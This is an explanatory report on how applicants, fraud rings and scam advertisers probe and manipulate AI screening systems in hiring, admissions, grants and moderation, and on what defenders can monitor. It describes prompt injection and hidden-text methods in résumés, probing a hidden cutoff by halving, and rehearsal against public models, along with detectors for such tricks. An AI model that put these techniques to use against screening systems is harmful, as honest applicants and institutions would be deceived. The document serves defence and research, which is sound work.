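# How adversaries probe AI gatekeepers in grants, hiring, admissions and moderation, and what defenders can monitor

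## What AI gatekeepers do and who tries to get past them

An AI gatekeeper is an AI system that scores, filters or flags submissions for an institution, either alone or before a human decides. Employers use these systems on job applications, colleges on essays and transcripts, research funders on proposals, journals on manuscripts, and online platforms on posts and advertisements. Most people who submit material are honest. A minority want something they could not get openly, such as an interview for a job they cannot do, student aid in the name of someone who does not exist, or an audience for a fake investment. Some of them learn from rejection and try again with a different method.

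Older gatekeepers matched keywords or applied fixed rules. Many newer ones use a large language model (LLM), a system that is trained on huge amounts of text and can grade an essay against a rubric. An LLM can also process text in a submission as an instruction, a weakness keyword filters don't have.

### The path of a submission

Suppose an applicant uploads a résumé to a large employer. The employer's applicant tracking system, the database that holds applications, receives the file and may log the time, account and network address. At this point the applicant controls nearly everything about the submission, including its content, how the file is built, the name on it and how many copies are sent.

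Software then extracts the text from the file. The AI usually reads this extracted text, which can differ from the page a recruiter sees on screen. Prompt injection, which is text placed in a submission to change how the AI reading it behaves, exploits this difference. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides prompt injection into two types. Instruction injection gives the AI a command, such as to rate the candidate highly. Data injection adds information without a command, typically a list of skills, invisible to a human reader, that the applicant hopes will improve the match with the job advertisement.

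*ResumeShield* (2026) notes that many pipelines sort a résumé into structured fields (employer, job title, skills) before they score it. This can make fabricated qualifications more reliable than commands, probably because there is a field for an invented skill but none for a command.

The AI produces a score or a flag, which the submitter normally cannot see, and the institution applies a cutoff. For example, it might advance the top fifty candidates or every submission that scores above 70 points. An adversary only has to get a submission past the cutoff, so a small gain changes the outcome for a submission just below it, though even a large gain may not help one that starts far below.

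A human may review files at this stage, and the errors they can find depend on which files they open. A recruiter who reads only the shortlist will see the manipulated résumés that got through, but not the good candidates the software wrongly dropped. A platform moderator who reads only flagged posts can find those flagged by mistake but will miss successful evasions, which carry no flag.

The submitter then gets feedback, which is anything they learn from the gatekeeper: a decision, a score, a reason, a delay or silence. Timing alone can be informative. Derek Mobley, who is suing the software company Workday for discrimination, applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform. According to ASE, an employers' association, he says the system rejected every résumé, some at one or two in the morning. A rejection at that hour suggests that no person read the résumé, but it does not prove it,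 because an employer can send a recruiter's decisions in an overnight batch.

Probing means submitting to a gatekeeper, or rehearsing elsewhere, to learn how it decides. For example, an applicant might send an employer two versions of a résumé under two names to see which one earns an interview. An applicant might also test résumés at home on a commercial scorer to work out what the employer's system rewards, which the employer can't observe. Escalation means switching to a method that takes more resources, is larger in scale or is more deceptive after an earlier one fails or stops working. For example, a seller whose misleading advertisement keeps getting rejected might start opening accounts in other people's names.

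Zhang and colleagues assume that applicants know AI screening is common but cannot observe or query the system they face. This assumption is reasonable for one applicant and one employer, but less safe when many employers use the same vendor's software, because each application then reveals a little about a shared system. Repeated applications do not prove an intent to probe, however. Mobley is a plaintiff with a grievance, and a monitor that only counted applications would have trouble telling someone like him from a prober.

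### How far institutions rely on AI

Estimates of AI use in hiring vary with who runs the survey and what it asks. SHRM, a professional association for human-resources (HR) staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Thirty-nine percent reported AI use in their HR departments, and 27% reported it in recruiting. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, based on a March 2026 survey, reports that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* describes a 2026 Resume Genius survey in which 79% of 1,000 hiring managers said their companies use AI somewhere in hiring.

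Both high figures come from companies that sell résumé services, and "somewhere in hiring" includes scheduling interviews. Only 35% of the managers in Bramwell's article said their companies screen or rank applications with AI, close to SHRM's 27%. A fair estimate is that a quarter to a third of employers use AI as a gatekeeper. The share of applicants who face one is probably higher, since SHRM found that 60% of extra-large organisations use AI in HR, compared with only 33% of small ones.

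Officially, AI in hiring mostly advises, but many companies let it do more. HR Dive, a trade news site, reported an August 2025 survey by Resume.org of companies that use AI in hiring: 35% reject candidates on its recommendation at any stage, 39% do so only in the initial stages, and 26% require human oversight of every rejection. A recommendation that nobody checks is in effect a decision. This matters legally in *Mobley v. Workday*. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court found it plausible that employers had delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday. On 22 June 2026 a federal judge declined to dismiss the central claims, according to CXM's *What the Workday Ruling Means for AI Hiring Discrimination* (2026), but the merits remain undecided.

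Colleges started later. Bloem, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions*, surveyed admissions leaders for the College Board about the 2024–25 cycle. Five percent of colleges used AI to sort and process applications, 3% to analyse written materials and 1% to score them automatically. A further 19% were considering AI for analysis and 16% for scoring. Only about one in eight of the colleges they approached responded. The cycle also ended before some of the best-known tools came into use, so the shares in 2026 are probably higher, though it is unclear by how much. In September 2026 the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to find out how widespread the practice is. The committee mentioned reports that some schools use AI for final admissions decisions or are considering it.

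Virginia Tech's essay reader is the best-documented case. The university received a record 57,622 first-year applications for fall 2025, each with four short essays, and two people scored every essay. In the cycle that opened on 1 August 2025, an AI model replaced one of them (Virginia Tech, 2025). If the human and AI scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale, a second person reads the essay. When both scorers were human, another reader was added only if their scores differed by more than four points. University researchers led by the psychologist Louis Hickman built the model using a large language model. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) state that it only confirms a human score and that people make every admission decision. Gecker (2025), in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*, reports that the tool can scan about 250,000 essays in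 under an hour, while a person needs about two minutes for each, and that the university expected to save at least 8,000 hours.

Under this design, an applicant has little to gain from manipulating the AI. Fooling the AI but not the human reader would make their scores differ, and a difference of more than two points brings in another human. The check would miss smaller distortions and essays that misled both readers in the same direction. An employer that lets software reject candidates before anyone reads their applications has no such check.

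Research funders have published less about their use of AI, so it is hard to say how many use it to screen proposals in 2026. A 2024 article in the journal *Data & Policy* describes a pilot at the "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain, in which an algorithm flagged health-research proposals that looked immature for removal before peer review. Its role was advisory, but a flagged proposal might never reach a reviewer.

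On large platforms, AI routinely makes moderation decisions because no workforce could read everything that users post. In August 2025, amid cuts to its British moderation staff, TikTok said that automation identifies and takes down more than 85% of the content removed for breaking its rules. Human moderators mostly handle appeals, user reports and difficult cases.

### Who the adversaries are

An individual applicant wants one job, college place or grant, and has a document, some spare time and probably a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues point out that hiding text in a PDF takes only ordinary editing software. But applicants have few chances to learn what works. A college applicant, for example, typically gets one decision per college per year, usually without reasons.

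Paid advisers see far more, because a consultant with forty clients a year sees forty sets of outcomes and can apply the lessons the next season. Most of this work is legitimate coaching, done for a fee and a reputation for results. It still worries admissions offices. Gecker reports that some highly selective schools have adopted AI tools to vet the curated applications that students assemble with expensive consultants. At the California Institute of Technology, applicants who submit research projects now discuss them on video with an AI chatbot, and faculty review the recording to learn whether the student can claim the work intellectually.

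Organised fraud rings seek money and submit applications in bulk. In colleges, they usually use ghost students, which are fake or stolen identities enrolled mainly to collect financial aid. They rely on lists of personal data, scripts and cheap labour. Because no single application matters much to a ring, it can lose most of them and study which ones get through.

State-backed groups may want revenue, access to an organisation's systems or influence over public debate. In hiring, the familiar example is North Korean workers who take remote jobs at foreign companies under borrowed identities. State-backed groups have salaried staff and can keep trying after a criminal business would give up.

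Scam advertisers have budgets and treat banned accounts as an operating cost. Ad review also returns decisions quickly, so they can experiment easily. Some use cloaking, which shows the platform's reviewer harmless content while users see something else.

For a defender, the most useful difference among these groups is how much they lose when an attempt fails. An applicant caught by an employer may lose the job and some reputation, so the threat of a penalty can deter them, while a ring loses one identity out of thousands. The categories also overlap. An adviser who sells the same trick to a hundred clients produces a hundred similar applications, which can look like a ring to the institution.

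### Preparation, AI writing and manipulation

Applicants who study a job advertisement and use its vocabulary for skills they really have are doing legitimate preparation, as are those who rehearse for an interview, with or without software. *Generative AI in Prehealth Applications* (Chuck, 2026) describes applicants to health-profession schools who use AI for essay feedback, interview practice and research on schools. Using AI to write is also common. The *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* (2026) from Hirevue, which sells hiring software, puts the share of candidates who use AI for their résumés at 71%. Even if the true figure is much lower, AI-polished prose is almost no evidence of bad faith.

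Preparation becomes manipulation when it involves deception about who is submitting, the facts, or what the document contains. A borderline case of the third type is an applicant who hides a list of skills they do have, so nothing in the file is false. This is still data injection, because the method depends on the recruiter not seeing what the machine reads. Listing the same skills in visible type would be preparation.

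The main dispute is over essays that AI wrote. Kaplan (2025), a test-preparation company, polled admissions officers at 220 leading US colleges in July and August 2025. Thirty percent said their college bans applicants from using generative AI to write the essay, 2% said it allows this, and 68% had no policy. Colleges are more tolerant of help around the writing: 27% explicitly allow AI for brainstorming and 4% ban it, while 21% allow it for feedback on a draft and 5% ban it. For each use, around seven in ten had no rule. Schools were already split in 2023, when, as Kaplan noted in an earlier survey, the University of Michigan's law school banned generative AI in applications and Arizona State's allowed it. The same essay can therefore be misconduct at one school and acceptable at another. Gecker reports that many colleges now have students certify that they have not used AI unethically,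 but this clarifies little where the college has not said what it considers unethical.

Strict enforcement would also fall more heavily on low-income applicants. *Low-income students more likely to submit AI admissions essays* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports on a review of tens of thousands of essays at a selective college, which found that their language grew more alike after AI tools appeared in 2022. Anderson, who teaches writing to first-generation and low-income applicants, argues in *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage* (2026) that admissions offices should be open about their AI-detection policies and procedures. Details of how a detector works also help people who want to beat it, but a college can largely meet Anderson's demand by publishing its rules, the consequences of a flag and how to appeal, while keeping the detector's thresholds private.

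### Base rate, precision and recall

Any system that flags manipulation will miss some manipulated submissions and flag some honest ones, and three quantities describe how serious these mistakes are. The base rate is the share of all submissions that are manipulated or fraudulent. Recall is the share of those that the system flags, and precision is the share of flagged submissions that are manipulated or fraudulent. Zhang and colleagues found hidden prompt injections in about 1% of nearly 200,000 résumés from the recruiting company hireEZ. That figure leaves out any hidden text their detectors missed and every other kind of fraud.

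A hypothetical detector screens 10,000 résumés, of which 100 are manipulated, a base rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the manipulated résumés, a recall of 90%, and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 honest ones, or 198. Only 90 of its 288 flags are correct, a precision of about 31%. At a base rate of 10%, the same detector would catch 900 of 1,000 manipulated résumés and wrongly flag 180 honest ones, so its precision would rise to 83%. At the 1% base rate, an employer that bought this detector for its 90% recall and rejected every flagged résumé would turn away about two honest applicants for each manipulator it stopped.

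## What repeated attempts reveal about a gatekeeper

The detector in the last example judged each résumé once. In practice, a rejected submitter can often try again, and can learn something about what the gatekeeper accepts even from a rejection with no explanation. How much an adversary can learn depends on their attempt budget: how many submissions they can make, how much money or effort each one takes, how soon they get an answer and how much information it contains.

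### The attempt budget

The table compares the four settings for a single submitter. The entries are rough orders of magnitude, and individual institutions differ a lot.

| Setting | Tries available | Cost of one try | Wait for an answer | Content of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts and advertisements | Hundreds or more | Almost nothing for a post; an account and a payment method for an advertisement | Seconds to a day | Published or blocked, often with the name of a rule |
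| Job applications | Usually one per vacancy, but dozens or hundreds across employers | Minutes to a few hours | Hours to weeks, sometimes forever | A form rejection or silence |
| College applications | One per college per year | A fee and several essays | Weeks to months | A decision, usually without reasons |
| Grant proposals | One or a few per call, where the funder sets a limit | Weeks of writing | Months | A decision, often with scores or reviewers' comments |

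Delay matters as much as the number of tries, because an adversary can only use an answer that arrives before the next attempt. A scam advertiser can change one image, see the result and change another within a morning. A grant applicant waits months, and by the next call the panel and the competing proposals have changed. But the slowest setting often gives the most detailed answers, and an applicant can learn more from two pages of reviewers' comments than from fifty blocked advertisements.

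Organised groups can make many more attempts than individuals. A fraud ring with a thousand stolen identities can apply to the same college a thousand times in one term.

### Learning a rule from its answers

The theory of probing grew out of spam filtering. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled it as a game between a classifier, which sorts email into spam and legitimate mail, and an adversary, who alters spam to get it through. Every alteration makes the spam less valuable to the adversary, since a message stripped of its sales pitch might pass the filter but would sell nothing. The adversary therefore looks for the changes that get the message delivered with the least loss of value, and makes them only if delivery is worth more than that loss. In the paper's spam experiments, a classifier built to anticipate this response could greatly outperform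 a standard one.

In their model, each side knows the other's costs and payoffs, and the adversary also knows how the filter works, so it has no reason to probe. The model also deals mainly with one move by each side.

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) dropped the assumption that the adversary fully knows the filter. Their adversary starts with one message that passes and one that fails, knows roughly which features the filter uses, and sends test messages to see which ones it blocks. The adversary only needs a message that gets through and stays close to the one they wanted to send, so they don't have to reconstruct the whole filter.

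For features measured on a continuous scale, their method relies on repeated halving. As a simple example, suppose a gatekeeper scores submissions from 0 to 1, passes everything at or above a fixed hidden cutoff of 0.62, and answers only yes or no. A submitter who can produce work of any chosen score starts at 0.5. This fails, so the cutoff is higher. A try at 0.75 passes, so the cutoff is between 0.5 and 0.75. Five more tries, each in the middle of the remaining range, narrow it to between about 0.617 and 0.625. After n tries the remaining range is 1/2ⁿ of the scale, so seven tries leave 1/128, which is less than 1%.

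Halving is fast because each try uses the previous answer. If the submitter had to send all seven tries at once, even spacing would work best, but would narrow the cutoff only to an eighth of the scale. Getting within 1% would take 99 simultaneous tries. At a college that decides once a year, a lone applicant would need seven years for the seven halving steps, and the cutoff would be unlikely to stay the same for that long.

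The example's other assumptions also fail for real gatekeepers. If an employer advances the top fifty candidates, the cutoff depends on who else applies. Few applicants could write an essay that scores exactly 0.625. If the scoring is noisy, one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half of the range, so a careful adversary has to repeat each step.

A filter that weighs thousands of features is much harder to learn. Lowd and Meek studied linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature and compare the total with a threshold. They proved that the number of queries an adversary needs grows only polynomially with the number of features, which computer scientists consider manageable. For continuous features, the adversary can get as close as they like to the passing message that differs least from the one they wanted to send. For yes/no features, such as whether a word is present,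 they can find a passing message that takes at most twice the minimum number of changes, provided all changes matter equally to them.

Lowd and Meek then attacked two kinds of spam filter trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. The median successful run disguised a spam message with 10 to 34 word changes, depending on the filter and the list of words the adversary could use. More than half the runs came within 17% of the fewest changes possible. But the median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, and the worst run took almost 6.5 million. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the adversary never found a starting point.

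Nobody can submit 9,000 grant proposals the way a spammer with a test account can send 9,000 messages. The gap between the two settings is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because Lowd and Meek designed their algorithms to be easy to analyse and expected that knowledge of the field would cut the number of queries significantly. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* later extended the results to a broader family of classifiers, again without requiring the adversary to map the whole boundary. Neither proof covers a large language model reading an essay, so the proofs are more useful for understanding what makes probing difficult than for predicting how many tries a modern gatekeeper would withstand.

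### Public and secret rules

If probing can uncover a rule, an institution might do better to publish it and plan for how people will respond. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule, and the Contestant, having seen it, may change their features at a cost before the Jury applies it. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance is worth 2, and the Contestant changes only if the cost is below 2. The Jury wants its verdict to match what the Contestant deserved before they changed anything.

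For example, a school may learn that pupils from homes with many books do better. If it starts to admit pupils on that basis, parents can fill an attic with unread books.

A gatekeeper's best response to gaming is often to set the bar higher than it needs to be. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example in which everyone at 50 points or above deserves to pass, and anyone can inflate their score by up to two points. A cutoff of 52 then sorts everyone correctly, but only because deserving people at 50 and 51 inflate their scores too. This is easier for some groups than others, and *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) found that making a classifier more robust to gaming widens the gap in burden between disadvantaged and advantaged applicants.

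Hardt and colleagues showed that a near-optimal rule can be computed efficiently for some natural types of cost, but for costs in general even a good approximation is computationally intractable. They tested their approach on review spam from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even with little gaming and only a rough estimate of the spammers' costs.

Many institutions prefer to keep their decision rules secret. Hardt and colleagues called secrecy "not a robust solution" because information leaks and outsiders can often infer a rule from its outcomes. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) later examined what happens when an institution does not publish its rule and applicants have to estimate it from whatever data they can get.

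*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies applicants who estimate the current rule as a weighted average of past rules. This is realistic for admissions, since universities often publish past cutoffs. They found that hiding the current rule can cause the institution to make more mistakes. An applicant who guesses wrong may alter their profile even when it gains them nothing, and the institution then has to learn from profiles that are harder to interpret.

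The penalty for secrecy depends partly on how long applicants remember past rules. In the model, applicants give each past rule γ times the weight of the rule that followed it. In some cases, the number of mistakes grows by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is ten when γ = 0.9. In others, the factor is the largest number of different profiles that applicants can alter to look the same. Both are worst-case results for a decision-maker that does not randomise, so they don't imply that a college would make ten times as many errors by keeping its cutoff private. They are still evidence against assuming that secrecy can only help.

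Most of this theory treats each decision as a single encounter. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) is an exception. It models repeated decisions that promote or demote people between levels, so what someone does now affects their later chances. This model fits a platform that gives trusted accounts more freedom better than it fits a college that sees most applicants once.

### Retrying against a noisy reviewer

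An adversary can also profit from repeated attempts without learning anything, if the gatekeeper sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose a noisy reviewer passes a weak submission 5% of the time. The chance that it fails n independent tries in a row is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. In general, with a pass rate of p, it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a gatekeeper wrongly accepts 5% of bad submissions, an adversary has a 51% chance of getting at least one through in fourteen independent tries, and a 64% chance in twenty. An error rate that seems acceptable for a single decision is therefore a weak barrier to someone who can try repeatedly.

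Human committees can be noisier than this. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees judged the same papers. A paper that the first committee rejected had roughly a 15% chance of acceptance by the second. Five independent tries at that rate would give a 56% chance of at least one acceptance.

However, the formula only works if the verdicts are independent, and usually they aren't. Suppose one weak submission in ten has a feature that fools the reviewer half the time, while the other nine never pass. The average pass rate is still 5%. After twenty tries, almost every submission with the feature has passed and none of the others has, so the overall chance of success is about 10%, not the 64% the formula gives. If a reviewer always gives the same verdict on the same file, resubmitting it doesn't improve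 the chance of success at all.

AI reviewers can come close to that extreme. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, had three AI models review each research paper three times. On a ten-point scale, the standard deviation of a paper's scores averaged only 0.10 to 0.28 points, depending on the model. They set two of the models to vary little, so other configurations may be noisier. Still, an author facing such a reviewer would gain little by resubmitting an unchanged paper.

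Applying to different institutions doesn't guarantee independent decisions either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. With twenty firms choosing at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead ranked applicants with a randomly chosen LLM, about 20% got none. In a second simulation with thirty firms, applying to all of them instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job if the firms' preferences were random, but only about twice as likely if they all used the same LLM.

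In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) found a similar pattern in ten newer models. They compared the base versions with the post-trained versions, which are trained further to be useful as assistants. The ten post-trained models unanimously rejected 17.3% of the simulated applicants, while the ten base models unanimously rejected only 5.6%. The agreement seems to come largely from skills and qualifications, so some of those applicants may have been weaker. But post-training also made most of the models less favourable to older applicants, and an honest person whom every system undervalues for their age can't avoid the problem by applying more widely.

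Correlation makes random retries less dangerous, but it also makes a trick that works on one system more likely to work on the next.

Repeated attempts can distort results even when everyone follows the rules. *Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions* (Ling, Sen and Ziani, 2026) models students who can retake an admissions test. Counting a student's best complete sitting raises the expected score above that of a single attempt, and combining the best section scores from different sittings raises it further, partly by keeping lucky results. Wealthier students benefit more because they can afford more attempts, so a high number of attempts can simply reflect wealth.

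### Rehearsal on a public model

The table's limits apply only to attempts made at the institution. An applicant can score a draft on a commercial model and revise it as often as they like, and the institution receives only the finished version.

Peer review provides the best evidence on how well repeated attempts work. Yang and colleagues used an AI agent to revise papers for up to eight rounds in response to an AI reviewer's feedback. The agent could change the wording and framing but not the experiments or numerical results. Across three reviewer models, the average score rose by 1.21 points out of ten.

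A subset of the revised papers was also scored by other models to test whether the gains would carry over to an unknown reviewer. The average gain was 1.42 points when the reviewer was the model used in rehearsal and 0.88 points, about 62% as much, when it was a different model. The gain varied widely between pairs of models, from 0.13 to 1.93 points, so an author who rehearses can't be sure of a large gain.

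The revisions may have changed more than the presentation. Three people compared 30 pairs of original and revised papers and judged that 20 pairs had the same scientific content. The conclusions and main claims differed most. Some revised papers may therefore have scored higher because their claims went beyond those in the original, which a careful human reviewer might notice.

In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the abstracts, spending about $1 and five minutes per paper. Taking the best of three rewriting styles, they got a statistically significant increase in the AI's rating for about 38% of 80 rejected conference papers. When they switched to a different reviewing model, fewer papers benefited, but those that did gained about as much. One paper for which the normal effort had not worked gained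 roughly another point with about 17 times the budget.

Hatzel and colleagues had more modest results with a larger sample. Ten rounds of revision based on an LLM's reviews raised the overall score for 36% of 984 papers. The same model reviewed and edited the papers, so the experiment does not show how the gains would transfer to a different reviewer.

Rehearsal can also make a submission better. In *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), an AI scientist revised rejected papers, including their experiments, in response to reviews. It resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the underlying ideas. A separate AI reviewer that had not guided the revisions also gave the later versions higher scores. Some institutions encourage this kind of preparation. Li and colleagues note that the machine-learning conference ICML offered authors AI feedback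 before its 2026 deadline. An institution that punished every sign of rehearsal would also punish many people who had used it to fix real mistakes.

### Pooled results

Rehearsing against a public model can raise an applicant's score, but it doesn't reveal a particular college's cutoff. Applicants can estimate the cutoff by pooling their results. In the halving example, someone who had to submit every attempt at once needed 99 attempts to get within 1%. If 99 applicants with evenly spaced scores each apply once and post their results on a forum, they have the same information after a single admissions cycle. The college receives 99 ordinary applications and may never see the forum.

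A paid adviser privately pools clients' results and also knows their grades and essays. In 2005, Lowd and Meek asked what an adversary could learn from passive observation alone when test queries would be impractical. Pooling makes that question matter in practice for admissions and grants.

There is little field evidence on how accurate such pooled knowledge is. Real decisions depend on more than one score, and people who succeed may be more likely to post than those who fail. Forums can also spread habits that just happened to accompany success. Imitation might even limit the damage. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) finds, in a model, that the harm to classification shrinks as applicants rely more on copying one another. A good adviser sees failures as well as successes, and so is probably a more serious source of leakage than a forum.

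### What incoming traffic can't show

An applicant might test twenty drafts at home, read a forum about last year's decisions and then apply once. The employer's logs would show only a new account and a single application. Neither a limit on attempts nor software that links repeated attempts across accounts would affect this applicant. Defenders who monitor only their own traffic can therefore find people who probe the live system, but they can't conclude from a lack of repeated attempts that nobody has studied it.

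The blind spot is largest in grants and admissions, where applicants get few live attempts and a patient one has good reason to prepare elsewhere. It is smaller in advertising, because a platform's decision may depend on an account's age, payment history and past violations, which no public model can reproduce. Scam advertisers therefore have to test at least part of their method on the platform itself, where each test leaves a record.

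Defenders can make rehearsal less effective without detecting it. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the average gain was about 38% smaller when the rehearsal model differed from the reviewer, so keeping the choice of model private has some value. But most of the gain remained, and keeping the model private doesn't stop adversaries from pooling outcomes. Checks on facts outside the document, such as asking a former employer to confirm a job, are harder to rehearse against, because wording that might raise a résumé's score from every LLM on the market won't change the employer's answer.

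An institution can also measure its exposure directly by having a public model revise a sample of old submissions for a higher score, then running both versions through its own gatekeeper. If many of the rejected submissions now pass with no new evidence, the cutoff is vulnerable to rehearsal, even if the logs show no suspicious retries.

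## Hidden text in applications and manuscripts

Hidden text stays in the submitted file, so defenders can still find it years later, and researchers have been able to count it in large archives of old applications. Nobody can do the same for rehearsal, because an applicant who rehearses at home submits a file that looks like anyone else's.

### How software reads text that people can't see

A PDF, the usual format for résumés and research papers, stores characters along with instructions for their font, size, colour and position. A PDF viewer follows these instructions, which can make text invisible to a human reader. The software that extracts text for an AI gatekeeper often keeps the characters and discards the instructions, so the gatekeeper receives hidden sentences in the same form as visible ones.

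Zhang and colleagues, who carried out the first large-scale count of hidden text in résumés, group the methods of hiding it by colour, size, position and layer. Text can match its background, be too small to notice, or sit outside the visible page or behind another object. It can also be in a PDF layer, which can hold content that viewers do not display.

These categories don't cover everything. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, adds transparent text and fonts that display one character while storing another. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it*, a syndicated New York Times article from 2025, mentions a candidate who put more than 120 lines of code in the file data of a headshot photo. Murray argues that a detector should not depend on how someone hid the text, because people keep finding new ways to do it. A detector that compares the text software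 extracts with the text a person sees stays useful longer than one that checks for known tricks.

For years, applicants have copied keywords from job advertisements into their résumés in tiny white letters so that keyword-matching software would rank them higher. This is called keyword stuffing, and it is a simple form of data injection. Zhang and colleagues found hidden skills and job-related text in résumés from 2019, before employers commonly used LLMs to screen. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Job seekers are using tricks like the ‘white font’ hack*, reported that applicants were reviving keyword stuffing against AI screening, while HR professionals on TikTok warned that companies had caught on and might blacklist people for it.

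### One résumé in a hundred

Zhang and colleagues studied two sets of résumés from hireEZ. The first has 83,277 résumés from a product that matches candidates to jobs, dated July 2024 to November 2025. The second has 113,405 from many employers' applicant tracking systems, dated July 2019 to December 2025. The researchers flagged 1.19% of the first set and 0.91% of the second, for a total of 2,030 of 196,682 résumés, or about 1%.

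They call this a conservative lower bound, because their detector must miss some hidden text. But in a manual check, about 14% of its flags were wrong. If that rate holds for both sets, the detector found closer to 1,750 real injections, or 0.9% of résumés. The true share could be higher or lower than 1%, depending on how many injections it missed.

Data injection appeared in 90.5% of the flagged résumés in the first set and 95.7% in the second. Most often, the hidden text was a list of skills. Other résumés hid descriptions of work experience, requirements copied from a job advertisement, or degrees and certificates. Only about 140 résumés, or roughly one in 1,400, contained a command, so an employer that guards only against commands is overlooking the more common problem.

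The commands were also unsophisticated. About 60% combined several well-known techniques, and about 28% were plain requests with no technique. Zhang and colleagues found no optimised attacks, which are strings that a computer search has tuned to push a particular model towards a chosen answer. Such strings often look like gibberish, and the detector's last step discards hidden text that seems accidental, so it might have mistaken one for a leftover from file conversion. Still, few job applicants have the expertise for these attacks, so it would be surprising if many had used them.

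The rates differ little between groups of applicants. In the newer set, they were 1.29% for applicants in Asia, 1.23% in Europe and 1.01% in North America. The rate was 1.26% for people with a master's degree and 1.07% for those with only a bachelor's. Technology workers accounted for the most cases, mainly because there were so many of them. Zhang and colleagues warn against using these figures to prejudge applicants. Doing so would also be pointless, since about 99% of applicants in the regions with the highest rates had nothing hidden in their files.

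A flag doesn't prove dishonesty either. Some applicants may have used templates that already contained hidden text, according to Duke University's account of the study, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026). The reviewers who checked the flags could judge whether the text looked deliberate, but not who had put it there.

All the data came from one company, which uses both of the study's detectors in its own products. The researchers had no record of which applicants advanced and chose not to test hidden text on live hiring systems, so the study doesn't show whether hidden text changes a gatekeeper's decision.

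### How the two detectors work

Zhang and colleagues' first detector, the Hybrid Cascade Detector, starts with four rules about how text appears on the page. It flags very small text, text close in colour to the background, areas where the pixels barely vary, and text that leaves almost no visible mark when software renders the page. The last two rules can catch text that is invisible for other reasons, such as transparency. About 98% of résumés pass all four rules and are not checked further. For the rest, an LLM receives only the suspicious excerpts and labels each one as manipulation or accident. The detector flags the résumé if the LLM labels any excerpt as manipulation.

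The second detector, the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer, turns every page into an image and separately extracts the text. A vision-language model compares the two, lists any extracted text that it can't find in the images, and judges whether someone hid it on purpose. Because the detector has no rules about colour or size, it may catch hiding methods that nobody has written a rule for.

| | Hybrid Cascade Detector | Visual Discrepancy Analyzer |
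|---|---|---|
| Flags among 62,029 résumés | 793 | 602 |
| Estimated precision | 86.1% | 92.7% |
| Average time per résumé | 1.35 seconds | 24.82 seconds |
| Average cost per résumé | $0.0001 | $0.0134 |
| Cost for about 200,000 résumés | $20 | $2,680 |
| Typical false positives | Decorative text, watermark fragments, unusual headers and footers | Visible text that the model reports as hidden |

The researchers estimated precision by checking samples by hand. Of the 517 résumés that both detectors flagged, they checked 100, and all contained real injections. They also found real injections in 60 of 100 résumés that only the cascade flagged and in 41 of 85 that only the analyzer flagged.

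These counts imply about 724 real injections among the résumés that at least one detector flagged, of which the cascade found about 94% and the analyzer about 77%. An employer that rejects flagged applicants could require both detectors to agree, which would catch about 71% of the 724 and produce very few false accusations. Running the analyzer only on files the cascade had flagged would cost around $11 for the whole batch.

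Neither recall figure includes injections that both detectors missed. To look for these, the researchers checked 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both had cleared, and found nothing hidden. They conclude that misses are probably rare, but at the usual 95% confidence level, finding none in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. That would be about 1,800 missed injections, more than twice as many as the detectors found. Checking a few thousand cleared résumés would give a much more precise estimate, but it would be slow because the reviewer has to compare the whole extracted text with the page.

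The comparison also leaves out about a quarter of the newer set, mainly because the analyzer ran out of time. This happened mostly with unusually long résumés. An employer that uses a tool like this needs a rule for files the tool can't process. Sending them to a person is safer than passing them automatically and fairer than rejecting them.

### Why general detectors failed

Zhang and colleagues ran three free prompt-injection detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained confirmed injections. DataSentinel caught 87 of the 100, but it flagged more than 9,000 résumés in total. Its precision was therefore 0.9%, slightly below the 1% expected from picking résumés at random.

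The other two made the opposite mistake. PromptArmor caught seven injections and PromptGuard caught five, with about a dozen flags each. Both are meant to find commands, but fewer than one in ten injections in the newer set was a command, so a tool that found every command and nothing else would have had a recall of only about 10%. Once extracted, a hidden list of programming languages is identical to a visible one, so no analysis of the words alone can tell them apart.

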